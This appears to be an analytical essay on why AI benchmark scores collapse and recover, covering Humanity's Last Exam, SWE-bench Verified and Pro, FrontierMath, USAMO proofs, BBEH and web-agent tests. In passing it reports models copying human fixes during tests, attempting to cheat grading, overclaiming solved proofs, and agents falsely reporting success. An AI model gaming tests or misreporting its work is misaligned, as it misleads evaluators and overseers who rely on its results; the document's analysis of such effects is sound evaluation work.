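The experts made over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers, and the public exam contains 2,500. At launch, the four models named above scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero mean little.

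Such a test has to start low. Suppose a model can answer 80% of a large pool of questions and always gives the same answer to the same question. If the makers keep only the questions it fails, it will score 0% on the finished test. A much weaker model that could answer only 40% of the pool would also score 0% on a test built around its own failures, so the launch score contains no information about how able the model is.

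The number of rejected questions is more informative. Fewer than one in five attempts to write a question for Humanity's Last Exam produced one that went forward, even though experts were trying to write questions the models would get wrong. Many of those attempts may have been small changes to the same question, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, the models that scored under 10% on the exam had probably answered a large share of the questions written for it.

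### Why scores rise again without any progress

In practice, models don't always give the same answer twice, so some questions pass the filter only because a model had an unlucky attempt. When the model takes the finished test, its luck returns to normal and its score goes up. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If q is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, its expected score on the questions it failed once is:

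expected score = average of q(1 − q) ÷ average of (1 − q)

Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions that the model gets right half the time and 1,000 that it can never answer. The filter removes about 500 of the first group and none of the second, which leaves 1,500. On a second attempt, the model answers about 250 of these correctly and scores 17%, although it hasn't improved. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero launch scores to this kind of noise. The effect was probably smaller on their exam than in this example, because most questions were kept only if several models all got them wrong.

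A different model can also score higher without being more able overall, because two equally able models can fail different questions. If the test contains only questions that the first model failed, the first scores 0%, and a second model that can answer 30% of them scores 30%. A forecaster who drew a line through the two scores would mistake this difference for rapid progress.

This effect can raise very low scores soon after launch, but it can't take them to 80% or 90%, because an equally able model will fail many of the same hard questions. A forecaster should therefore expect scores on a new test of this kind to rise quickly at first, and should pay more attention to later changes.

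### Is such a test fair to every model?

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that removing the questions a model finds easy lowers that model's score more than it lowers other models' scores. The researchers filtered four existing tests of language understanding, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions, removed the questions that most classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few easy questions remained. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

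Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for all models. On MNLI, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score about 33%. The scores were so close together that the rankings became unstable. A model also dropped several places when it was tested on data it had filtered itself, unless it was already near the bottom, and none moved up.

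The same thing happened when people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on the questions written to fool it, while most other models scored near chance and the largest ones did better. Phang and colleagues had only a few such tests, and all their models are now very old, but the basic problem doesn't depend on the kind of model. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

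Humanity's Last Exam shows little sign of this unfairness, perhaps because it used several models as filters. On the text-only questions, o1, which was one of the filters, scored 7.8%, while DeepSeek-R1, which was not but has roughly similar ability, scored 8.5%. With about 2,150 questions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

ARC-AGI-3 relied much less on this kind of selection. Its makers wanted games that were hard for AI, and early tests with models influenced the design. They rejected games that random play could win too often, but they did not describe a rule that removed every game a leading model could win. ARC-AGI-3's launch score was therefore better evidence of a real weakness than a similar score on a filtered exam would have been.

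### Filtering also collects broken questions

A capable model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong, so a filter that keeps failed questions also keeps the broken ones. Suppose that 3% of the questions in a pool are broken in this way and that the filtering model can solve 80% of the others. The filter keeps a fifth of the good questions and all of the broken ones, so about 13% of the finished test is broken. If a better model can solve 90% of the good questions, the broken share rises to 24%. Test makers who filter with stronger models therefore have to check the remaining questions more carefully.

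Phang and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments. Human annotators had disagreed more often on the questions that survived filtering, though some of these questions may have been hard or ambiguous rather than wrong.

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. Later audits by Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with about 15% of the public answers, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single expert's disagreement counts. In July 2025, the research group FutureHouse had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which offers a corrected edition of the exam, concludes that such flaws distort both scores and measurements of how well models judge their own certainty.

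The most recent audit covers the 202 text-only physics questions. Ansari and colleagues looked at the 98 that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They judged that 86 of these failures came from a faulty question or official answer, 4 from grading errors and 8 from the model's own mistakes. After they removed those 86 questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

That corrected score may be somewhat too high. The auditors looked only at questions the model had failed, so every removal raised its score. Removing 86 of 202 questions also implies that 43% of the physics section was faulty, far more than the 15% disagreement rate for the whole exam. If only 15% of the physics questions were faulty, and the model had failed all of them, its corrected score would be about 56%. But Claude Fable 5's score rose almost as much, from 47.0% to 75.7%, even though its answers weren't used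 to select questions for the audit. This suggests that many of the questions were faulty, although two strong models might also fail the same good questions.

Faulty questions explain little of the low scores at launch. The best model at launch, o3-mini, got 15.3% of the physics questions right. Even if 43% of the questions were faulty and all of its correct answers were on sound ones, its score on the sound questions would have been only 27%.

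Regression to the mean also can't explain much of the rise in physics from 15.3% to 47.3% before any corrections. OpenAI's o3-mini wasn't one of the models used to filter the questions, so its launch score already included most of the gain a model gets from failing different questions than the filtering models did. GPT-5.6 Sol had tools, which the launch models lacked, and contamination may also have helped it because the questions had been public for over a year and a half. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.0% without tools. Most of the rise probably reflects real improvement in physics, even though the way the exam was made partly caused the low starting score.

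## What happened when SWE-bench was replaced?

In September 2025, the best score on SWE-bench fell from over 70% to 23% when SWE-bench Pro replaced SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score on Pro was 80%. These coding tasks come mostly from public projects, so a model may have memorized the answers in training, whereas ARC-AGI's makers kept their test tasks private. Many of the coding tasks are also faulty, and some faults lower scores while others raise them.

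### What a model has to do

One SWE-bench task is to fix a bug in Django, a tool for building websites, that allowed usernames to end in a line break. The programmer who fixed it changed two lines of code.

A model has to write its own fix without seeing the project programmers' fix or the hidden tests used for grading. The programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them.

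The original benchmark has 2,294 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers looked for vague descriptions and unfair tests to create the Verified edition, with three reviewing each task. Most of the 500 remaining tasks require small code changes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study of whether maintainers would accept passing code, the sampled human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines.

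### What SWE-bench Pro changed

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe the successor they built at Scale AI. They wanted tasks that could take a professional hours or days, so they left out any fix shorter than 10 lines. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two lines changed. The average fix in Pro changes 107 lines across four files.

| | SWE-bench | Verified | Pro |
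|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,865 |
| Projects | 12 | 12 | 41 |
| Languages | Python | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| Tasks kept private | 0 | 0 | 1,134 |

SWE-bench Pro has three parts. Developers usually report scores on the 731 public tasks. Another 276 tasks come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups, and Scale AI publishes the scores on these but not the tasks. The remaining 858 tasks resemble the public ones but come from different projects, and Scale AI holds them back to check later whether models have overfitted to the public set.

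To discourage contamination, Deng and colleagues chose public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share their own code on the same terms. They expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The barrier is weak, since anyone can still download the code. When OpenAI tested models for memorised answers in February 2026, it found some contamination in Pro, though less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

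Pro also gives the model more information. Staff at Scale AI rewrote each problem description and added a list of requirements, along with the names that the hidden tests expect for new functions. When Deng and colleagues removed these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject working solutions for using the wrong names. But the requirements also supply details that the model would otherwise have to work out, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from unfair tests.

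### How far did the same model fall?

GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort got the launch score of 23.3%. Scale AI had limited each model to 50 turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result) and $2 of computing per task. It later ran some models again with up to 250 turns and no spending limit. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%, and GPT-5 at high effort rose from 25.9% to 36.3%. Deng and colleagues' paper gives GPT-5's second score as 41.8%.

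On its *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, Scale AI described the fall of almost 50 points at launch as a massive drop. Between 10 and 25 of those points, depending on the model, came from the limits on turns and spending, so the launch comparison overstated the difference between the two tests.

GPT-5 also had trouble with the harness. Deng and colleagues used an AI judge to sort GPT-5's 541 failed attempts under the tight limits. GPT-5 never submitted a fix in 394 of them, and the judge attributed 380 of those to misuse of the harness's tools. Consistent with this, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher on OpenAI's own coding harness than on a bare command line, compared with a difference of only 4 points for GPT-5.4.

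Comparing one model's scores on both tests in the same harness gives a fairer measure of the fall. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* and *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, two tables of results from February 2026, allow this comparison. SWE-agent is an open-source coding harness, and mini-SWE-agent is a simpler, related one.

| Model | Harness | Verified | Pro | Fall in points |
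|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-agent | 78.2% | 51.6% | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 77.8% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-agent | 76.0% | 50.5% | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 68.4% | 43.0% | 25.4 |

Wizwand collects other people's results, but at least one of these figures has good outside support. CAIS measured Opus 4.5 at 51.4% on Pro with a different harness, and Anthropic had reported 51.6%. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 with SWE-agent is less certain, because Scale AI got 43.7% with that harness. With Scale AI's number, the fall would be 32 points instead of 25.

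So the same model, Opus 4.5, lost about 27 points, little more than half of the headline fall. It went from solving nearly four in five tasks to solving half, which is still far above zero. On the logit scale, its score fell by 1.2 units, compared with 3.6 for o3 between the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

### Was the old score too high or too low?

Progress on Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

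They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution with a different name failed.

Another 18.8% had tests for work that the task description didn't mention. In one case, a programmer had fixed three problems with a mathematical function at once. The task described only one, but the tests checked all three. The other 5.1% had various other faults.

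Such faults lower scores, because a model can follow the task description and still fail. Contamination raises scores, and OpenAI found clear signs of it. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models for up to 15 turns per task, varying the prompts to draw out memorized details. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change for the Django username task, and the lines where it belonged, when given little more than the task's number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could also reproduce fixes from memory.

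These examples were hand-picked from persistent questioning, so they don't show how often memory helps a model in an ordinary test. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly specify. In its private reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

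Contamination is especially helpful on faulty tasks, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the name or setting that the tests require. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks in a normal run, they added 6 points to its score. Some of those solutions may have been good guesses, but memorization may also have helped on tasks with fair tests, where nobody would notice it.

Suppose a model scores 80% on Verified, or 400 of 500 tasks. About 82 tasks are faulty, and the model passes 31 of them from memory. It has then solved 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. The headline score is lower than this, even though contamination raised it. Memory may also have inflated the 88%, but a forecaster can't assume that a contaminated benchmark overstates ability overall.

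An Anthropic model has since scored 93.6% on Verified, above the benchmark's apparent ceiling of about 84%, as a commenter points out in a discussion on Brian Lovin's site. That score requires passing at least 50 of the 82 faulty tasks. The commenter wondered whether the audited tasks were unrepresentative or the score was illegitimate, but a model can also pass faulty tasks by learning to guess what a test's author had in mind.

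### From 23% to 80% in eight months

Scores on Pro kept rising quickly after OpenAI recommended it in February. OpenAI reported a rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, but the two scores are hard to compare. According to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale AI's standard harness with tight limits, while Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% in Anthropic's own harness.

| Date | Model | Score on public tasks | Conditions |
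|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | Standard harness, 50 turns and $2 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | Standard harness, 250 turns, no spending limit |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | Scale AI's standard ranking |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | Anthropic's harness |
| November 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | Scale AI's standard ranking |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.9% | Reported by developer |

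The November figures come from *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by Morph, a company that sells coding tools. Under Scale AI's looser limits, the best score rose by only 15 points between late 2025 and June 2026. That probably understates progress, because the strongest models of the summer and autumn lead only the list of developers' own results. But the headline rise of 57 points certainly overstates it, since a higher budget alone would have raised the starting score by 10 points or more.

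Some models also raised their scores by copying the human fix, which was sometimes still in the project's history or available online while the model was working. This differs from contamination, because the model looks the answer up during the test instead of remembering it from training. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because of this copying. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, the order of the leading models changed, and GPT-5.5 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro in OpenAI's harness, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests.

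Copying doesn't explain all the high scores. CAIS hid each project's history and blocked access to the main sites that host the fixes, though it warns that capable models may find other routes. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored 51.4%, almost exactly what Anthropic had reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly more than Anthropic's figure. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes similar precautions that the Chinese developers of a science model took in August. A forecaster can't rule out copying in scores from developers who don't mention such safeguards.

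The startup tasks offer another check, because their code has never been public and models can't have memorised the fixes. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on them, compared with 22.7% on the public tasks. By June 2026, the best score was 47.1%, by Opus 4.6. The rise is fairly good evidence that some of the recovery was genuine. Looser limits may have contributed here too, since they more than doubled Sonnet 4's score on the public set.

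### How can a model pass a broken task?

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

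If 30% of the tasks are broken, Claude Fable 5 must have passed some of the broken ones, because it had already scored 80.3%. OpenAI's counts show roughly how many.

| | AI agents' count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks whose main fault is a test that checks too little | 30 | 69 |
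| Broken tasks passed for other reasons, at least | 26 | 36 |

These are minimum figures because they assume the model solved every sound task. If it solved only 90% of them, it passed 109 of the 200 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 153 of the 249 by the engineers' count.

Part of the answer is that "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post from the day after OpenAI's February recommendation, describes one such task from the forum software NodeBB. The task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address. In both relevant tests, the new user still supplied an email address, so a model could pass without adding this feature.

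The post reports an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, in which such lenient tests were the most common problem. OpenAI's reviewers found them less often, the agents in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. The rates may differ because of the audit's sample or its reliance on Claude, or because OpenAI closely reviewed only the tasks its filter had flagged. If the filter missed many lenient tests, more of Fable 5's points were undeserved than the table implies.

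The other broken tasks have tests that require something the description omits or contradicts. A model can still pass these if it guesses well. In a task from the book catalogue Open Library, the description specified one space, but the hidden test required two. A model might have produced two by following the surrounding code instead of the instructions. OpenAI's agents could read the rest of the project, which often clarified vague descriptions, and they still judged 200 tasks broken, so guessing correctly probably requires some luck.

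Recalling or copying the original code helps a model pass a flawed test more than guessing does. The LessWrong post describes a task where a program has to check that a value is not in a list. The original programmer got the check backwards and the test copied the mistake, so a model that writes correct code fails, while one that recalls or looks up the original code passes. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI's launch notes for GPT-5.5 in April had already warned of evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's own checks had flagged a subset of problems, according to its notes for Claude Opus 4.7.

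Later scores make the ceiling look even less firm. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 89.9%, so it passed at least 126 of the tasks the agents counted as broken, or at least 175 of those the engineers did. Strong models can evidently pass tasks labeled "broken", but a pass or fail on one reveals little about whether the model did the work properly.

Scale Labs now also ranks models on "SWE-Bench Pro V2 Full", where Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 99.2%. If V2 repaired or removed the faulty tasks, these scores suggest that faults caused many of the remaining failures on the original. Memorisation could also have raised the scores, since the original tasks had been public for about a year.

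### How much of the fall was difficulty?

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.6 points lower on Pro than on Verified. This is the best drop to break down by cause, because both scores came from the same harness. Three things could have contributed to it: harder tasks on Pro, memorization that helped more on Verified, and grading that was unfair more often on Pro.

Differences in grading may explain part of the drop from Verified to Pro. About 23% to 25% of Pro's public tasks had faults that make a correct solution fail, compared with about 16% in Verified. If Opus 4.5 had failed every such task on both tests, the difference would have lowered its Pro score by 7 or 8 points relative to Verified. The effect would be smaller if Opus 4.5 could guess what some of the tests required, or if it would have failed some of the faulty tasks anyway. Pro's lenient tests, which these figures leave out, may have raised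 its score by a few points.

The only direct figure for contamination is the 6 points that GPT-5.2 may have gained from almost impossible tasks. Opus 4.5 could also recite fixes, so it plausibly gained a similar amount. Grading and memory would then account for at most about 14 of the 26.6 points, leaving 12 or more for difficulty.

This estimate omits a potentially large effect, because memory may also have helped on Verified's sound tasks. Two models scored 13 and 16 points lower on the altered coding tasks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. If memory had inflated their original scores by the full difference, and inflated Opus 4.5's score on Verified by as much, memory and grading together could explain up to 24 points of the drop, and difficulty would explain almost none of it.

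That extreme is hard to believe. Pro's fixes are about six times as long as those METR sampled from Verified, and Deng and colleagues found that success rates fell sharply as fixes involved more files. Removing Verified's 161 one- and two-line tasks could alone have lowered Opus 4.5's score by 10 points, to 68%, if it solved all of them. Difficulty probably caused about half of the fall or more, with contamination and grading accounting for the rest in unknown proportions.

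Researchers could narrow this down with information that already exists. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI has published its estimates but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recompute old scores using only the sound tasks. Scale AI's 858 held-out tasks are the closest available match to a fresh test for Pro, but the company said it would keep those results off its public leaderboard. The difference between public and held-out scores would show how much contamination had inflated the recovery. Verified has no equivalent set, although renewed tests such as SWE-rebench partly serve the same purpose.

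### What developers use now

Epoch AI had once estimated that only 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks were faulty, partly because every task came from a fix that the project's maintainers had accepted. Their acceptance shows that the human fix was good, but the tests may still reject a different correct fix. OpenAI examined little more than a quarter of the benchmark and found faulty tasks amounting to about 16% of the whole.

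In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Elliot Stewart's October *Epoch Brief* describes as an auditing project to provide consistent information on benchmark quality. Reviewed benchmarks are labelled "verified", "flawed" or "not enough information", and SWE-bench Verified is now labelled "flawed". A label is a useful warning, but forecasters would benefit more from knowing how many tasks are faulty and whether the faults raise or lower scores.

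The harness needs the same scrutiny. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness moved scores on Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness and token limits for Verified, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models and removed the older results from its default chart so that the upgrade wouldn't look like a sudden advance in AI.

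Developers have partly moved to tests that nobody else can inspect. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal benchmark Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe the tasks or how it checked them. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have also announced scores on their own tests. Keeping a test private protects against contamination, but it prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks, and a company can choose which results to announce. Ganhotra argues that internal tests should meet the same standard as public ones, with a published record of how people checked the tasks, what they removed and what they did about leaks.

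Newer public tests cover different kinds of work. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* has separate rankings for answering questions about a large body of code, writing tests and restructuring code. The top three models on the question-answering ranking score between 59% and 63%, with margins of error of about 5 points, so their order is uncertain. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long projects. An average attempt at one uses 27 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Frontier models solved fewer than 30% of the projects in June 2026, and they tried to cheat the grading in 13.8% of attempts.

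That score leaves room for growth and is high enough for improvements to show. But the benchmark has only 20 tasks, so each is worth 5 points, and a model at 30% could easily score 10 points higher or lower by luck. SWE-Marathon will show a large advance in long software projects, but forecasters should not read much into small differences between the leading models' scores.

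## Did other collapses follow the same course?

The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 and SWE-bench Pro passed 80% within eight months of launch. On other tests that replaced easier ones, passing 80% took from four months to about a year and a half. One of those tests seems to have no public score from a recent frontier model.

### From answers to proofs

Every answer in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, is a whole number, so a program can mark it. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 87.3% on the 2024 problems at its high reasoning setting (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*). That March, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025, *Proof or Bluff?*) tested models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems and requires full proofs. Students qualify for it partly through AIME. Experienced olympiad competitors graded the models' proofs,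 and o3-mini earned 0.9 points out of 42, or 2%.

Inflation explains little of the drop. Even if o3-mini's AIME score was 20 points too high, correcting it would still leave a fall from 67% to 2%. The problems were harder and the kind of work was new, and the two scores aren't enough to separate the effects of those changes.

The models' mistakes suggest that training contributed to the collapse. Developers had rewarded models for final answers that a program could extract from a box, and many models boxed an answer even when the problem didn't call for one. Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the conditions of one problem, then gave only 2 as its answer. Models also called crucial steps "trivial" and assumed that a pattern in small cases would always hold, yet they almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

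The size of the fall also depended on having people grade the proofs. When Petrov and colleagues used o3-mini as the grader, it gave its own proofs 19.5 points, or 46%.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that language models were still far from rigorous olympiad-level reasoning, and that existing training methods might not be enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they added after the first round of grading, scored 25%. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 30%, compared with 5% for the original, though nearly all its points came from the two easiest problems.

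*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites the gold-medal standard that a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The system earned 35 of 42 points, or 83%. The contest was different and the system used far more computing on each problem, so comparing its score with those from March doesn't cleanly measure the recovery over those four months. But the international olympiad is no easier than the American one, and the conclusion drawn in March was clearly a poor guide to what AI systems could do in July.

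### FrontierMath

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of new problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI. Leading models solved under 2% of them at launch, although they scored over 90% on older tests such as GSM8K. A program still checks the final answer, so the main change was in difficulty. The original 300 problems make up Tiers 1–3. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, which has 50 problems meant to resemble short research projects.

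| Date | Best score found, Tiers 1–3 | Best score found, Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | |
| July 2025 | | 6.25% (o4-mini) |
| September 2025 | 24.8% (GPT-5) | |
| March 2026 | 50.0% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 38.0% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| May 2026 | | 48% (AI co-mathematician) |
| June 2026, corrected problems | | 88% (Claude Fable 5) |

The first year's scores would have been easy to misread. According to a comment from Epoch AI on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two scores, one of at most 10% and the other of at least 25%. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11%, and it didn't know how OpenAI had reached the higher figures. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives GPT-5's score in September 2025 as 24.83%. A forecaster who compared that with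 o3's higher score from December 2024 would have seen no progress in nine months.

The later part of the record has a different flaw, because the benchmark itself contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350.

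These errors probably hid much of the recovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the Pro version scored 50.0% on Tiers 1–3, where 128 of the 300 problems later needed fixing or removal. If the model never got credit on a faulty problem, it solved about 87% of the sound ones, or 75% if only a third of the 300 had errors that mattered. Anyone who concluded from the published score in March that half the benchmark was still too hard for the model was probably quite wrong.

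Tier 4 has the same difficulty. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a research system that solved 23 of the 48 private problems (48%) in May. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them, but the system had no limit on computing, unlike the models Epoch AI normally tests. Nineteen of the 50 Tier 4 problems turned out to be faulty. If the system solved none of those, it solved between 74% and 79% of the sound ones. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected set in June, which is therefore a much smaller advance than the jump from 48% suggests.

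OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of those 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so it is fair to worry that its models' scores are inflated, but one small check is reassuring. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never received. GPT-5 Pro therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI didn't have and 11% of those it did.

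Epoch AI started another test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a program checks each proposed solution, and a mathematician must confirm it before it counts in the headline results.

### General reasoning, task by task

BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks, such as sorting words and spotting sarcasm, and the best models score above 90% on it. In February 2025, Kazemi and colleagues at Google replaced each task with a harder one in the same area to make BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH). They kept increasing the difficulty until the two Google models they used as references scored below 70% on every task.

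In the old test, models had to evaluate expressions such as "(not True) or False". Making the expressions longer barely increased the difficulty for the reference model, which solved them with a line of Python. The researchers then replaced some of the terms with statements that are true or false, such as one about the capital of Canada.

Because each new task has an older counterpart, the launch results show on which tasks models' scores fell. The table compares GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model.

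| Old task | Replacement | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count objects in a short list | Count them in a very long list with distractions | 6.5% | 90.0% |
| Work out a date | Solve linked problems about dates and times | 45.5% | 76.5% |
| Evaluate a true-or-false expression | The same, with factual statements mixed in | 22.5% | 67.0% |
| Spot sarcasm | Judge three Reddit replies at once | 38.5% | 24.0% |
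| Recognise a humorous name | Pick the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0% | 16.0% |

When the test came out, o3-mini already avoided the collapse on counting, but it did worse than GPT-4o on sarcasm and humour. Kazemi and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had gained most on formal problems and little on softer skills such as common sense and humour, a difference that a single average hides.

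The sarcasm task also shows that a change of format alone can lower a score. A model gets credit only if it judges all three replies correctly. If it judges each one correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it scores 0.9³, or 73%. By the same calculation, o3-mini's 24% corresponds to about 62% on single replies, which is still poor but looks much less like a collapse.

The headline average exaggerates weak spots as well. For n tasks with accuracies a₁, a₂ and so on, in percent, the official score is a harmonic mean:

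score = n ÷ [1/(a₁ + 1) + 1/(a₂ + 1) + … + 1/(aₙ + 1)]

A few very low results can therefore greatly lower the whole score. DeepSeek-R1's ordinary average across the 23 tasks was about 35%, but its official score was 6.8%, largely because it got 0% on two of them. Raising those two results to 10% would lift the official score to about 15% but add less than a point to the ordinary average. Models that scored below chance on a task had mostly reached a length limit before giving an answer, so some of the lowest results partly reflect that limit.

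The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on the official measure, and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%. With every question weighted equally, they scored 23.9% and 54.2%. Comparing the old 90% with 9.8% mixes two kinds of average and leaves out reasoning models, which scored higher.

It is unclear how well the leading models now do on BBEH. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) describes even the strongest reasoning models' scores as modest, but it gives no figures and may be repeating the launch results. The formal tasks have probably become much easier for models since the launch, but there is no good evidence on whether the humour and sarcasm tasks have too.

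### Web agents

A web agent is a model that operates a browser, for example to compare flights. By early 2025, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source Browser Use both succeeded on close to 90% of tasks in WebVoyager, the most popular test on live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) built Online-Mind2Web, a new test with 300 tasks on 136 sites, and had people check the results. Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Browser Use on 30.0%.

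Two very different agents had looked equally good on the old test, WebVoyager. Many of its tasks needed hardly any browsing. Xue and colleagues wrote a trivial agent that typed a query into Google and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of the tasks on the new test.

The old grading was also lenient. A language model graded attempts from the screenshots and the agent's final message, and it often accepted false reports of success. Its grades differed from people's on 29% of Browser Use's attempts at the new tasks.

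The easy tasks on Online-Mind2Web, which a person can finish in five steps or fewer, allow a rough estimate of how much the old scores were inflated. The Google-only agent solved nearly half of them, about the same share as on WebVoyager, so they may be about as hard as WebVoyager's tasks. By human grading, Browser Use solved 55% of them and Operator solved 83%.

On that basis, about 35 of the 60 points that Browser Use lost were inflation from grading and shortcuts, and 25 came from harder tasks. For Operator, only about 7 of its nearly 30 lost points were inflation. These figures are crude because tasks equally hard for a search script may not be equally hard for a real agent. But 35 points is far more than the 8 that GSM1k found in school mathematics, and the inflation didn't require contamination.

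Reported scores then rose quickly. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 reached 88.2% in September 2025, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a collection of published results. OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and the company behind Browser Use later claimed 97.0% for its commercial agent. That company used its own AI judge to score the agent, so part of the recovery may come from the same fault that the new test was meant to fix.

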